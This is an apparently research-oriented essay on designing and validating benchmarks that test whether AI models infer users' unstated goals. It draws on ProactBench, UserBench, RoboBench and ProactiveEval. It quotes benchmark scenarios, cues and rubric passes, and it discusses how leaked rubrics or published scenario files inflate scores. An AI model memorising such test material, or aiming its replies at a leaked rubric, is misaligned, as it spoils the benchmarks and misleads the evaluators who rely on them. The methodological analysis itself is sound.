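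An assistant can't use a cue that the user never mentions, much as it can't use data from a missing sensor. Terse users reveal less in each message, so ProactBench's plans adjust the pace of disclosure. The hidden goal in the same scenario may therefore become recoverable at different turns for different users.

Designers also have to keep the goal from becoming clear too soon. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) contrasts goal transparency, where an observer should be able to identify the goal as early as possible, with goal privacy, where the goal should stay hidden as long as possible. A latent-goal benchmark needs the goal to be at least partly hidden before the scored turn and identifiable by the time that turn arrives.

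### Recovering a goal by asking

Even if the cues fit several goals, the assistant may be able to identify the right one by asking. *π-Bench* calls a hidden intent recoverable if the opening request omits it but the assistant can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or elicit it with a targeted question. The simulated user answers any question that clearly targets a hidden intent, so this definition alone would cover even an arbitrary preference that nobody could have inferred.

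The models rarely settled an intent by asking a question. They settled 8% to 12% of the intents that way and 44% to 63% without asking. The simulated user had to supply the rest.

An assistant needs less evidence to ask a good question than to infer the answer. It only has to see that several goals are plausible and that they call for different help. The store worker's first two cues, the meeting and the notes, raise the assistant's uncertainty about the goal from 1.16 to 1.50 bits of Shannon entropy, because a complaint and a request for responsibility have both become serious possibilities. A question that settled the goal would therefore remove more uncertainty at that point than at the start. Asking "What do you want to get out of Wednesday's meeting?" would be better than guessing.

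Questions also interrupt the user. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot that asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. In their example, a person says they want a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches the pasta. The person then adds it to the pot, which confirms the goal without a question.

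Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* why people leave some goals unstated. Suppose a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. They don't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They may want to see both sights, but they don't say so because every route they can imagine includes them. An assistant that knows about the metro can suggest taking it, which meets the stated request but skips both sights.

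Their method looks for "bottlenecks", the states that every successful route passes through according to the user's own understanding of the task. Since the assistant doesn't know exactly what the user believes, it collects the bottlenecks from every understanding the user might plausibly have and treats them as possible hidden subgoals. If one plan can satisfy all of them, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it looks for the question with the lowest expected total cost:

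Q(s) = C(s) + P(yes) × V(yes) + P(no) × V(no)

C(s) is the cost of asking about subgoal *s*, and each V is the expected cost of the questions still needed after that answer. Suppose the assistant can find a route through the centre but none across the river, and each question costs 1. It should ask about the river first, for an expected cost of 1. If the tourist wants to cross the river, no plan will work. If they don't, the route through the centre works whether or not they want to go there. Asking about the centre first would cost 2, because the assistant would still have to ask about the river.

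Similarly, an assistant that is unsure whether the store worker wants more responsibility or more pay can prepare the review without asking, but it should ask before writing an opening line for the meeting. The method assumes that users recognise a subgoal when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have thought to mention it. That seems reasonable for a river crossing, but people may be less sure what they want from a conversation with their manager.

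### Testing a scenario by removing its cues

Nobody knows the real likelihoods for a scenario like the store worker's, but a designer can test whether the cues affect what assistants do. In a *cue-removal test*, the designer runs the same scenario several times with different evidence and grades every reply against the same rubric:

| Version | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| Surface request only | How often general knowledge or generic good advice is enough to pass |
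| One cue removed, for each cue in turn | Whether the score depends on that cue |
| All cues | How the assistant does on the normal test |
| Goal stated | Whether the assistant can provide the help once it knows the goal |

Suppose an assistant passes 20% of the time with only the request, 60% with all the cues and 80% when the user states the goal. The cues then give two-thirds of the improvement that stating the goal does. If the assistant passed 55% of the time with only the request, its 60% score with the cues would be little evidence that it had inferred the goal. If it passed only 25% of the time even when told the goal, the problem would be its ability to help or the rubric.

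A designer who removes a cue from a stored dialogue also has to remove it from any earlier assistant replies that repeated it. Replacing the cue with a neutral fact of similar length would keep the message natural. Each version of the dialogue needs several sampled replies because a model's replies vary. Harfi and colleagues do not report a test of this kind, although their method of replaying single turns would make one fairly easy to run.

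*π-Bench* reports a partial version. Some of its tasks belong to groups in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. The experiment removed the earlier sessions and ran only the last task in each group, with six groups for each of the five users. Proactivity fell for all three models:

| Model | With earlier sessions | Without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 64.9 | −13.6 |
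| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.9 | 52.1 | −9.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 64.8 | 59.7 | −5.1 |

The average drop was 9.5 points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. These results are good evidence that the history helps assistants anticipate what the user wants. But GPT-5.4 kept 83% of its score without the sessions that were supposed to contain essential information.

Several things could explain the score that remains. Some intents, like the links in the reading list, need no history, and others may be clear from the opening request, as in the pharmacist's email task. The assistant can discover others by asking, and the task's files may contain evidence for more. The published averages don't separate these explanations. A breakdown by intent would help, as would a version with every hidden intent stated at the start.

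The average may also understate how much the history matters for the intents that need it. If only a third of the intents depended on earlier sessions, a 9.5-point drop overall would mean a 28.5-point drop on those.

An experiment with real conversations shows how large this effect can be. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion, which contain 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. They tested whether models could use earlier information when replying, which is a broader skill than inferring hidden goals. One model answered 1,533 of the users' messages with five different kinds of context, and a judge compared each answer with a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 2:

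| Context given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.431 |
| Three preceding messages | 1.622 |
| Messages recorded as necessary | 1.763 |
| Ten messages chosen by keyword search | 1.426 |
| Ten preceding messages | 1.625 |

Replacing the three preceding messages with the recorded ones improved the score by 0.14 on average, and by 0.455 on the 167 messages whose reference reply used information from outside the current thread. Such messages are rare in real conversations. In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages needed information from outside the current thread, and the other messages accounted for 96% of the improvement in that sample.

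Behnam and colleagues wrote each reference reply from the recorded messages alone, so a model that saw the same messages had an advantage in matching it. This could explain some of the improvement on messages that needed no memory. The two contexts also had different headings, which may have affected the results. The larger improvement on the 167 messages is still hard to explain unless the model used the information.

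They also found that giving a model more context can lead it to use information it doesn't need. When a message required nothing from earlier, models without context never referred to a past conversation. They did so 29.2% of the time when they saw messages selected for the current one, and 60.8% of the time when they saw ten messages selected without regard to it. Labeling the same ten messages "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns from the chat made models 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to use them.

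A benchmark that tests assistants without the user's history should therefore also test them with another user's history in its place. In the researcher's reading-list task, for example, the replacement sessions could establish a different research theme. An assistant that uses the history should then choose different papers. If its score against the original intents stays the same, it is probably relying on something other than the history.

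### Whether people can recover the goal

Even a full cue-removal test cannot always show whether an assistant missed good cues or the cues were too weak. Giving people the same evidence helps distinguish the two.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models infer the goals of people wearing devices such as smart glasses. The benchmark has 3,482 recordings from 363 participants, about 30 hours in all, and each recording has a reference goal. The evidence includes video, sound, information from the wearer's apps and records of past behaviour. People chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best model about 84% of the time. Most of the goals can therefore be recovered when the alternatives are listed, and some of the model's errors occur even though the evidence is sufficient.

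An assistant doesn't usually get a list of possible goals, and the models did much worse without one. The larger models produced a relevant goal only about 57% of the time when they had to describe it in their own words. The 93% figure for people comes from choosing from a list, so it doesn't show how many goals they could have named unaided. It also depends on how plausible the wrong options were, since almost any goal would look recoverable if the other options were implausible.

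Veerabadran and colleagues also varied the kinds of evidence the models received, which is similar to removing cues. Relevant kinds improved the results, and irrelevant kinds did little harm. Noisy kinds, such as app data in which only a few details bore on the goal, helped less. A cue that would be sufficient by itself may likewise help less in a long conversation.

Harfi and colleagues had people grade replies for ProactBench, but these raters saw the rubric and a list of the disclosed cues. Their grades can be used to check the judge, but they can't show whether someone reading only the conversation would have seen the need. A more direct study would stop each dialogue at a scored turn and ask people to write down what they think the user wants and what help they would offer. If most of them thought the store worker was facing a complaint, the scenario would need a better cue, no matter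 how many models had failed it.

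## Writing cues that imply the goal without stating it

Making a weak cue stronger is harder than it sounds, because the easiest way to do it is to give away more of the goal. Cues aren't supposed to name the hidden goal, but they differ greatly in how much of it they reveal. The store worker might make any of these remarks while asking for the summary:

| How explicit | What the worker says | What the assistant still has to infer |
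|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | "The office printer is out of colour ink." | Everything, because the remark fits every goal equally well |
| Neutral fact | "My manager's put in 15 minutes with me after close next Wednesday." | What the meeting is for, with help from other facts |
| Hint | "I'd like my manager to see how much I handle alone." | What the worker wants the manager to do about it |
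| Outright statement | "I'm going to ask for more responsibility on shifts." | Only what help to give |

The printer affects how the summary should look but doesn't indicate why the worker wants one. A neutral fact like this is evidence of the goal only when combined with other facts.

A writer can't grade a cue without reading the dialogue around it, because a fact's place on this scale depends on what the user has already said. The hatchback would be an irrelevant detail in a conversation about fuel prices, but it becomes a cue once the user has spent several turns preparing equipment that has to travel in it.

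### The cost of one blunt cue

Suppose a scenario writer decides that the meeting is too vague and changes the first cue to "My manager's given me 15 minutes next Wednesday to ask for extra duties." In the style of the earlier illustrative calculation, say that this remark has a likelihood of 0.5 if the worker wants more responsibility and 0.01 under each of the other two goals. The probability of the intended goal after this cue alone is

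(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

The three original cues together raised the probability of the goal to only 0.65. With the new version, the probability is already 0.85 without the weekly notes and the clean record, which raise it to 0.96, so an assistant could ignore both and still be fairly sure of the goal. The scored turn is meant to test whether the assistant can combine three facts, but it would only test whether the assistant had read one sentence. The score wouldn't show which of these the assistant had done, because the rubric requires the same help either way.

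This cue is over-explicit because it nearly states the goal, leaving nothing to infer. The problem is a few extra words ("to ask for extra duties"), which a simple search for the wording of the recorded goal would miss because the goal is recorded as expanded shift responsibilities. Writers should look closely at any phrase that gives an event's purpose, because that purpose is often the user's goal.

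### Hints and plain evidence

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how a remark can convey more than it says. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and another person replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will suspect a further point, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice called this kind of unstated content an *implicature*.

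Listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that speakers are cooperating. Under Grice's "cooperative principle", people should make contributions that suit the purpose of the conversation. His more specific maxims are that they should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they have evidence for, be relevant and be clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives his example of a driver who is low on petrol and hears that there is a station around the corner. That reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the speaker thinks it is open. The speaker can cancel the implicature by adding, "but I don't know whether it's open."

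The store worker's hint works the same way. Someone who says they would like their manager to see how much they handle alone expects the listener to wonder what they want. A neutral fact can be a cue even if the speaker doesn't expect this. Two more examples show the difference. In one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce Grice's account of meaning, an oncoming driver flashes her lights at you at night. You conclude that your own lights are off because you recognise that she wants you to think so. In Grice's own example, Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead, but she can tell that from the head without thinking about his intentions.

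The hint is like the flashed lights. The meeting is like the head, because it is evidence about the worker's plans whatever the worker means by mentioning it. The worker probably means nothing by it, but the scenario writer is in Herod's position, having included the meeting so that the assistant will draw a conclusion from it.

A writer can roughly tell the two kinds of cue apart by cancellation, which means adding "I'm not getting at anything" after the cue and seeing what remains. The remark about handling things alone would lose most of its point, but the meeting would still be in the diary.

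Grice also helps explain why a badly placed cue is easy to spot. He noted that surplus information can mislead listeners into thinking it has a particular point, and in a benchmark the cue does have one. If the worker asks for a summary of till figures and then mentions a meeting for no apparent reason, a reader who assumes the remark is relevant will ask how the meeting relates to the figures, and will then be close to identifying the goal. Language models learn from text written by people who make such assumptions, so they probably react to an out-of-place detail in much the same way.

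### ProactBench's rules for cues

Harfi and colleagues require the simulated user to disclose cues as background detail, not as direct hints. In the streetscape message, for example, the user writes that the drainage markups and clash notes are still open "because the coordinator's out this week". The absence explains why the work is unfinished, so a reader needn't look for another reason the user mentioned it. "By the way, our coordinator is out this week" would convey the same fact but draw far more attention to it.

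Another rule requires at least one cue to come from a different area of the user's life than the scenario itself. Harfi and colleagues don't argue for this rule, but it plausibly helps by preventing an assistant from finding all the useful facts just by looking for ones on the same topic. In one food scenario, such a cue comes from the user's photography. The user is planning meals for a road trip and mentions a stop to photograph the sunrise, which means no breakfast until mid-morning.

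This rule makes the first one harder to follow, because facts from elsewhere in someone's life are more likely to seem out of place. The sunrise stop fits because it obviously affects the meals. If the store worker had mentioned training for a marathon, that would have been much harder to explain in a conversation about cash variance. The store worker's three cues barely follow this rule. They all concern the job, and the closest thing to another area of life is the bullet journal where the worker keeps the weekly notes.

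The limit of one main cue per message does not restrict how strong that cue can be, so a message containing only the blunt version of the meeting would comply.

The scenario record has a field for cues but none for decoys, equally specific details unrelated to the goal. Without decoys, an assistant trained to respond to any unusual detail might score well without judging which details matter. The simulated users do add some irrelevant material, though how much depends on their style.

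### Inferring from one fact and combining several

On an emergent turn, such as the streetscape one, a single cue has to be enough. The user has already said the drainage markups and clash notes are open, so a reply that only lists them adds little. The user hasn't said what the coordinator's absence means for the project, but an assistant can work that out from ordinary knowledge of how projects run.

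A critical turn requires a conclusion that no single cue supports. The road-trip user has said they will be away for two nights with only a motel mini-fridge, and has mentioned the sunrise stop. In the next message, they say they have several ripe tomatoes and some wilting lettuce to use up, and that wasting food makes them "feel sloppy". An assistant that considered only the tomatoes might suggest salsa, and one that considered only the trip might suggest food that fits in a small fridge. Qwen3.5-397B passes by connecting the two, pointing out that the user won't be home for at least three days and that delicate produce won't last that long.

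The rubric gives only partial credit for advice on the tomatoes and lettuce that ignores the trip. This is sensible because the user has practically asked for help with the produce. The sunrise stop, a cue from another area of life, is not needed to reach the conclusion here, although such a cue might be needed on a different turn. The benchmark scores this reply at turn 3, one turn before critical turns are supposed to begin. Harfi and colleagues report that this happens with a small fraction of scored turns.

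The store worker has had the same goal all along, and each cue adds evidence for it. In the road-trip dialogue, the trip and the ripe tomatoes instead combine to create a problem that neither would cause alone. If the user cancelled the trip, the tomatoes could wait another day or two and there would be nothing to infer.

| | Store worker | Road trip |
|---|---|---|
| What the cues do together | Make an existing goal more probable | Create a need |
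| Effect of removing one cue | The goal becomes less certain | The need disappears |
| What an assistant is likely to get wrong | It settles on a rival goal | It treats each fact separately |

The probability method suits the first kind. For the second, a writer can check more directly by comparing good advice based on each fact alone with good advice based on both. If the advice based on both just combines the two separate pieces, the turn doesn't test synthesis.

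### How terse and chatty users change the evidence

ProactBench gives each simulated user a communication style based on the Communication Styles Inventory, a psychological model with six traits. Users may be more or less expressive, precise, aggressive, questioning, emotional and concerned with the impression they make. Treating each trait as present or absent gives 64 combinations. Harfi and colleagues kept 24 and dropped the rest, such as a user who is both talkative and exact, because they were hard to write naturally.

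Expressiveness also sets message length. Terse users write one or two fragments or a single short sentence, without pleasantries, while chatty users may drift and add asides. Of the 198 dialogues, 116 have terse users and 82 have chatty ones.

A cue is hard to hide in a short message. One terse user signs off with a 13-word message, "Plain-text packet is final. I'll send tonight and load the hatchback after work." The hatchback is one of the few specific things in it. Following Grice, a reader might well think that someone who uses so few words had a reason for mentioning it. A chatty user can surround a cue with complaints about rush hour and jokes about caffeine, which makes it harder for the assistant to pick out.

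Chatty users reveal more facts, and those who are also emotional tend to reveal their motives. The road-trip user mentions the tomatoes, then adds that they hate waste and how it makes them feel, which moves the message from a neutral fact towards a hint. A terse, precise user might write only "Tomatoes ripe. Lettuce wilting." The assistant would have to infer that the user wanted to save the food.

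Harfi and colleagues found that some user styles were harder than others and that, for most kinds of scored turn, the differences were similar across all 16 models. It's unclear what makes a style hard, because each style has only 3 to 13 dialogues, and chatty and terse users differ in tone, how many facts they disclose and how much irrelevant material they include. To separate these effects, a benchmark would need to disclose the same facts at the same turns in both styles and vary only the words around them.

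The Planner writes the rubrics without access to the user's style, so they should not be more lenient when the user is difficult. The style still has an indirect influence, because the turn-by-turn plan paces the cues to suit it.

### Indirect answers in UserBench

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains a much larger collection of indirect remarks. Its simulated users are planning trips and have preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The collection covers 82 possible preferences and has 902 ways of expressing them, an average of 11 each. Each wording had to imply the preference unambiguously without stating it explicitly.

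The second condition leads writers to use more explicit cues. In one of the benchmark's examples, a traveller who wants a direct flight says that they keep a tight schedule and "prefer travel routes that minimize transit time". This avoids the word "direct" but leaves almost nothing to infer. A remark such as "I have a client call an hour after we land" would be closer to a neutral fact, but it would fail the second condition because it also fits other preferences, such as one for an airline that is rarely late.

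GPT-4o plays the user and adapts these wordings to the conversation. It reveals a preference when the assistant asks a specific question about it. If three turns pass without such a question, it volunteers a preference. Even the printed examples vary in how explicit they are. One user hints at wanting hotel parking by saying how reassuring it is to know that their car is "well taken care of". Another says outright that they get restless during long layovers and prefer shorter journeys even if they cost more.

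Most of these remarks are also easier to interpret than a cue in ProactBench because the assistant has just asked about the subject. If the assistant asks about airlines and the user says they always feel looked after on United, the assistant takes the remark as an answer, much as the driver does with the remark about the petrol station. In ProactBench, nobody has asked about the hatchback, so the assistant has to notice that it matters.

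The published results cover 11 models from 2024 and 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Score with one choice | Preferences disclosed | Score with several choices | Preferences disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% | 0.710 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% | 0.673 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34% | 0.612 | 42% |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on which flight, hotel or other option the assistant recommends. When GPT-4o could recommend several options instead of one, its score more than doubled, even though it learned barely half as many of the user's preferences. Qian and colleagues reasonably attribute such gains to guessing and covering more options, not to better understanding.

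These figures give little evidence of whether the models could interpret indirect remarks, because with one choice, about two-thirds of the preferences never came up, even for Claude 4 Sonnet. The main results also have no matching condition in which users say plainly what they want, so they can't show how much the indirect wording lowered performance.

### The same goal in two wordings

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, make that comparison in a test of models that plan actions for robots. The model sees a scene and receives either an explicit instruction, such as "Retrieve a drink", or an implicit one, such as "I'm thirsty". The image and the correct plan are the same in both cases. A language model wrote each implicit instruction from the image and the explicit goal, and people then checked it. The current results, scored out of 100, include models from 2026:

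| | Explicit | Implicit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 61.4 | −18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.9 | 61.5 | −12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 50.8 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 without the image | 74.9 | 38.5 | −36.3 |
| People | 59.9 | 61.1 | +1.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on explicit instructions but lost almost 19 points when the instruction became implicit. People's scores did not drop, which is good evidence that the scene and the implicit wording give them enough information to infer the goal. However, people scored well below the models on explicit instructions, so something other than understanding the request was holding them back, and it could also have hidden a small effect of the wording. The two Claude models may have lost more than people did, but they scored about the same as people on implicit instructions.

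Seeing the image raised GPT-5.4's score by about 12 points when the instruction was implicit, but made no difference when it was explicit. An implicit instruction such as "I'm thirsty" doesn't specify what the robot should fetch, and the scene helps settle it.

Luo and colleagues also had a sample of 50 implicit instructions rated for whether the goal could be inferred from the scene. A judge that saw the images gave an average of 5.0 out of 5. A text-only judge gave 4.9, which is suspiciously high given that it couldn't see the scene. The human scores are more convincing than these ratings.

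One possible remedy is to prompt a model to work out the user's intention before it plans. Luo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 implicit items, telling the models to infer the intention, then the relevant objects, then the desired result. On the 61 planning items, the scores changed by +1.6, 0.0 and −3.1 points respectively. On the 39 yes-or-no items, they rose or fell by about 5 points, or two items. The difficulty therefore doesn't seem to come from failing to consider what the user wants, at least for these models.

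Someone who tells a robot "I'm thirsty" is hinting, and expects it to act. Users mention background facts without that expectation, so the results may not apply to such facts. The paired design would still be easy to reuse. A designer could write the store worker's first cue as a neutral fact, a hint and an outright statement, and replay the same scored turn with each. Two assistants that both pass after the statement might differ a great deal after the neutral fact, and a normal benchmark, which uses a single version, would test only one level of explicitness.

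### Planted cues and natural conversation

A cue can be suitably subtle and still be unlike anything real users say. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a sign that this matters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, a study of what language models infer about their users. They used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to look for 13 attributes, including education, income and whether the user has good intentions.

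One set of probes was trained on 15,000 artificial messages, each consisting of a greeting, a planted cue about the user and an ordinary task. Another set was trained on conversations without planted cues. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The ranges cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Probes trained on | Tested on planted cues | Tested on natural conversations |
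|---|---|---|
| Planted cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The probes trained on planted cues were almost perfect on new messages of the same kind but did badly on natural conversations. The other probes did about equally well or somewhat worse on planted cues. Holmov and colleagues conclude that planted cues can produce internal representations quite different from those that arise when a model gradually forms an impression of its user.

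Part of the gap may also come from how the right answer was defined. In the artificial messages it was the attribute that the cue expressed, but in the natural conversations it was the model's own inference about the user, which is a less clear-cut target. The "natural" data also mixed about 27,000 real conversations with 31,000 adversarial prompts. The study is only indirect evidence about latent-goal benchmarks because it concerns attributes such as income, not hidden goals.

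ProactBench's cues are much less crude than a sentence inserted before an unrelated task. They arrive over several turns, and the simulated user is instructed to write messages that could pass for iMessage or WhatsApp texts, with no lists and no announcements of what the user is about to ask. Still, one language model invented the cues and another wrote them into the dialogue. A designer could test how natural they are by mixing these messages with real ones that contain similar facts and asking people to mark any detail that seems planted. If readers picked out the coordinator or the hatchback much more often than the equivalent details in real messages, assistants might be able to as well.

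## How the scenario and the test setup give the goal away

Even a subtle, natural cue proves little if the assistant can learn the goal some other way. Some leaks happen while the simulated user is talking. Others exist before it writes its first message, in the scenario record, the assistant's instructions or its training data. Eight kinds are worth checking for, and the store worker's scenario could suffer from any of them. These examples are hypothetical:

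| Leak | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Shared wording | The goal and a cue both contain the phrase "extra duties" |
| A request that implies the goal | "Summarise my figures so that my manager sees how good I am" |
| An out-of-place detail | The user mentions a private meeting in the middle of a question about rounding |
| Task information in the prompt | The assistant's instructions carry the title "Employee prepares for promotion talk" |
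| Sight of the rubric | The assistant reads "Pass: helps the user make a case to the manager" |
| Overlapping prompt examples | The assistant's prompt includes a worked example about a cashier who wants a promotion |
| An informed earlier reply | A model that had read the scenario wrote the assistant's second reply and mentioned the promotion |
| Publication | The assistant's training data include the scenario file |

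Wording that gives away the goal in a scenario can help any assistant that notices it. Publishing the scenarios distorts comparisons between models more, because it helps only models trained after the release.

The wording of a request can give away the user's hidden goal. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated town, where users ask about the residents. The assistant can see where everyone is, but it has to look up private facts, such as whether someone is free. In one test, users asked where a resident was when they wanted to know whether that person was free. A standard assistant that chose its own look-ups scored 0.28 out of 1 for meeting this unstated need. It scored 1.00 when users asked what one resident believed about another, since that question almost names the fact to look up. Each score comes from only five questions, run three times.

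The setting can also give the goal away. In a night scene from the larger version of the test, people's visible locations and activities already suggested who was available. The standard assistant scored 0.80 in that scene, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 in the other three.

### Who sees what in ProactBench

Harfi and colleagues designed ProactBench around four threats to its validity:

- **Rubric leakage.** An assistant that saw the rubric or the schedule of scored turns could aim its replies at them.
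- **External context.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the assistant's side of the stored dialogues. If it had read the scenario, its replies could have passed the hidden goal on to all 16 models that later continued those dialogues.
- **Information dumps.** A user might disclose every cue at once, hence the limit of one main cue per message.
- **Style-confounded scoring.** A judge that knew the user's style might reward a reply for matching the user's tone.

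The last of these concerns fair grading more than leakage. The main defence against all four is to restrict what each model in the test can see:

| | Hidden goal and plan | User's profile | User's style | Rubric | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No | Writes it | Yes |
| Simulated user | Whatever the Planner passes on | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assistant | No | No | No | No | Yes |
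| Judge | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

One of their experiments suggests what would happen if the rubric leaked. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote its replies on recovery turns with the rubric in its instructions, and human raters preferred the new reply to the old one in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. Even when the old reply had passed, they preferred the new one 70% of the time.

Harfi and colleagues present this mainly as evidence that people like proactive help. It also suggests that a leaked rubric could distort scores badly, since the rubric changed the replies this much without adding any facts about the user. But the experiment measured preferences, not pass rates. They point out that the instructions also signalled to the model that someone would grade its reply, which may explain part of the effect.

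Withholding the scenario from Gemini removes one way the goal can leak into the conversation history, but an assistant can also guess the goal and state it. Suppose it tells the store worker at turn three, "You could use this to ask for more responsibility." Any model that takes over at turn six will have the answer in its history. Gemini passed about two-thirds of the emergent turns when tested, so its early replies in the stored dialogues probably contain smaller but useful inferences that other models can build on.

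To see how much the choice of model mattered, Harfi and colleagues reran 20 of the plans with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. Of the 11 models they could compare, nine scored higher on the new dialogues. The overall rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.80), but Qwen3.5-9B fell from first to seventh on emergent turns. Scores may have risen because GPT-5.5 did more of the inferring in its earlier replies. But the number of scored turns also changed for most models, from 94 in the old dialogues to 63 in the new ones, which could have affected the scores too.

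### The ban on naming the goal and the audit

Harfi and colleagues call their ban on naming the hidden goal the "anti-circularity" rule. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios under this rule, and then the turn-by-turn plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the auditor from another family of models, ran four checks on each plan:

| Check | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Blank slate | Whether the assistant starts with any information it shouldn't have |
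| Logical-necessity path | Whether the cues are sufficient to infer the goal |
| Constraints | Whether the plan suits the user's profile and style |
| Inference specificity | How clear the rubric is, on a scale from 1 to 10 |

Of the 250 plans, 210 passed and went on to the next stage. Three were then lost to technical errors, and nine more were removed for breaking the rules for the Planner or the simulated user during the conversation, leaving the 198 dialogues.

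Using an auditor from another model family makes sense because a model may overlook its own habits. However, none of the four checks, as Harfi and colleagues describe them, directly enforces the ban. The blank-slate check covers what the assistant knows in advance, whereas an over-explicit cue comes later, from the user. Such a cue would pass the logical-necessity check, since a goal is easy to infer once the user names it. The ban therefore depends mostly on whether GPT-5.4 followed its instructions.

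The pass rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many leaks there were. Each scenario has a plan for each of ten styles, so one bad cue could appear in ten plans. A designer could test an auditor by adding plans with known leaks, such as the blunt version of the store worker's first cue ("to ask for extra duties"). If the auditor passed most of these, its approval of the other plans would be weak evidence that they don't leak.

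### Does "one-on-one" name the store worker's goal?

The store worker's recorded goal is to prepare a self-review and a speaking order for "a short one-on-one with the store manager", in support of a request for more responsibility. The words "one-on-one" and "store manager" also appear in the first cue, "Store manager added a 15-minute one-on-one after close next Wednesday." This scenario seems to have passed the audit in at least one style, because Harfi and colleagues quote a reply from the benchmark about what looks like the same one-page summary.

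The cue arguably breaks the ban. The goal covers both what the worker needs to prepare and why, and the cue names the meeting they need to prepare for. Anyone who knows that an employee is about to meet their manager can offer some talking points. If the rubric accepted any help with preparing, an assistant could get full credit without considering what the worker wanted from the meeting.

However, the assistant never sees the recorded goal, so it can't notice that the words match. Shared words matter only if they help the assistant infer the goal. "My manager wants to see me for a bit next Wednesday" avoids both phrases but provides almost the same evidence. The cue also leaves out the reason for the meeting, which the assistant has to infer. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a complaint was still twice as likely as the intended goal after this cue.

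Counting the shared words shows how misleading they can be. The table ignores minor words such as "the" and treats singulars and plurals as the same word:

| Text | Words shared with the recorded goal | Does it give the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface request | None | No |
| Meeting | store, manager, one-on-one | No |
| Weekly notes | None | No |
| Clean record | manager, shift | No |
| Blunt version of the meeting | manager | Yes |

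By this count, the original cue about the meeting is the most suspicious and the blunt version looks safer, even though it practically states the goal.

On balance, the cue does not give away the hidden goal, but it may give away some of the help that the rubric rewards. The problem lies more in the record than in the cue, because the record combines the worker's goal with the meeting where the worker could pursue it. A better version would record the goal as "get more responsibility on shifts" and mention the meeting only in the cue. The Planner would then have a clearer basis for a rubric that requires help making the case for more responsibility, not just help with a meeting.

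### Task information in ProactiveEval

*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that start conversations themselves, using 328 situations in six areas such as persuasion and help through smart glasses. Harfi and colleagues criticise this benchmark because its models are often given "environment metadata that would leak the goal in our setup". Whether that is a fault depends on which of the benchmark's two tasks is being considered.

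In the dialogue guidance task, the assistant receives a target, such as encouraging the user to budget, along with two to four steps towards it. It then has up to six turns to lead a simulated user there. The target is the assistant's own goal rather than a hidden goal of the user's, so telling the assistant about it is not a leak.

Liu and colleagues also ran this task without the target, on ten situations from each area. The scores are out of 10:

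| Model | With the target | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.15 | 6.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.92 | 7.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 8.98 | 7.93 |

Knowing the target clearly helps, so the normal scores don't measure how well models notice what users need. The scores without the target aren't a clean measure of that either, because the judge also considers tone and brevity.

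The criticism applies more strongly to the other task, target planning, in which the assistant has to work out the target from a description of the user and of the event that prompts it to speak. In one published example, the event is the assistant's recent visit to a "virtual reality music experience", and the correct target is to recommend an "experimental virtual reality music experience". In another, the assistant has learned "effective budgeting techniques", and the target is to encourage "effective and enjoyable budgeting techniques". An assistant could do well on both examples by finding the main noun phrase in its prompt and putting a verb in front of it.

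These examples may be easier than the final test. The music example matches the text from which a model first generated the target, before Liu and colleagues made the situations harder. Three models of different sizes tried to guess the target in each situation. If most succeeded, another model replaced general statements with concrete details and added three or four irrelevant sentences. This rewriting could be repeated up to five times. In the final situations, at most one of the three models guessed correctly.

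Even so, some of the overlap is deliberate. The rewriting prompt requires the event description to keep reflecting the target and to "include its key entities". This is reasonable, since a description without them might point to a different target. ProactBench takes the opposite approach and bans the goal's name.

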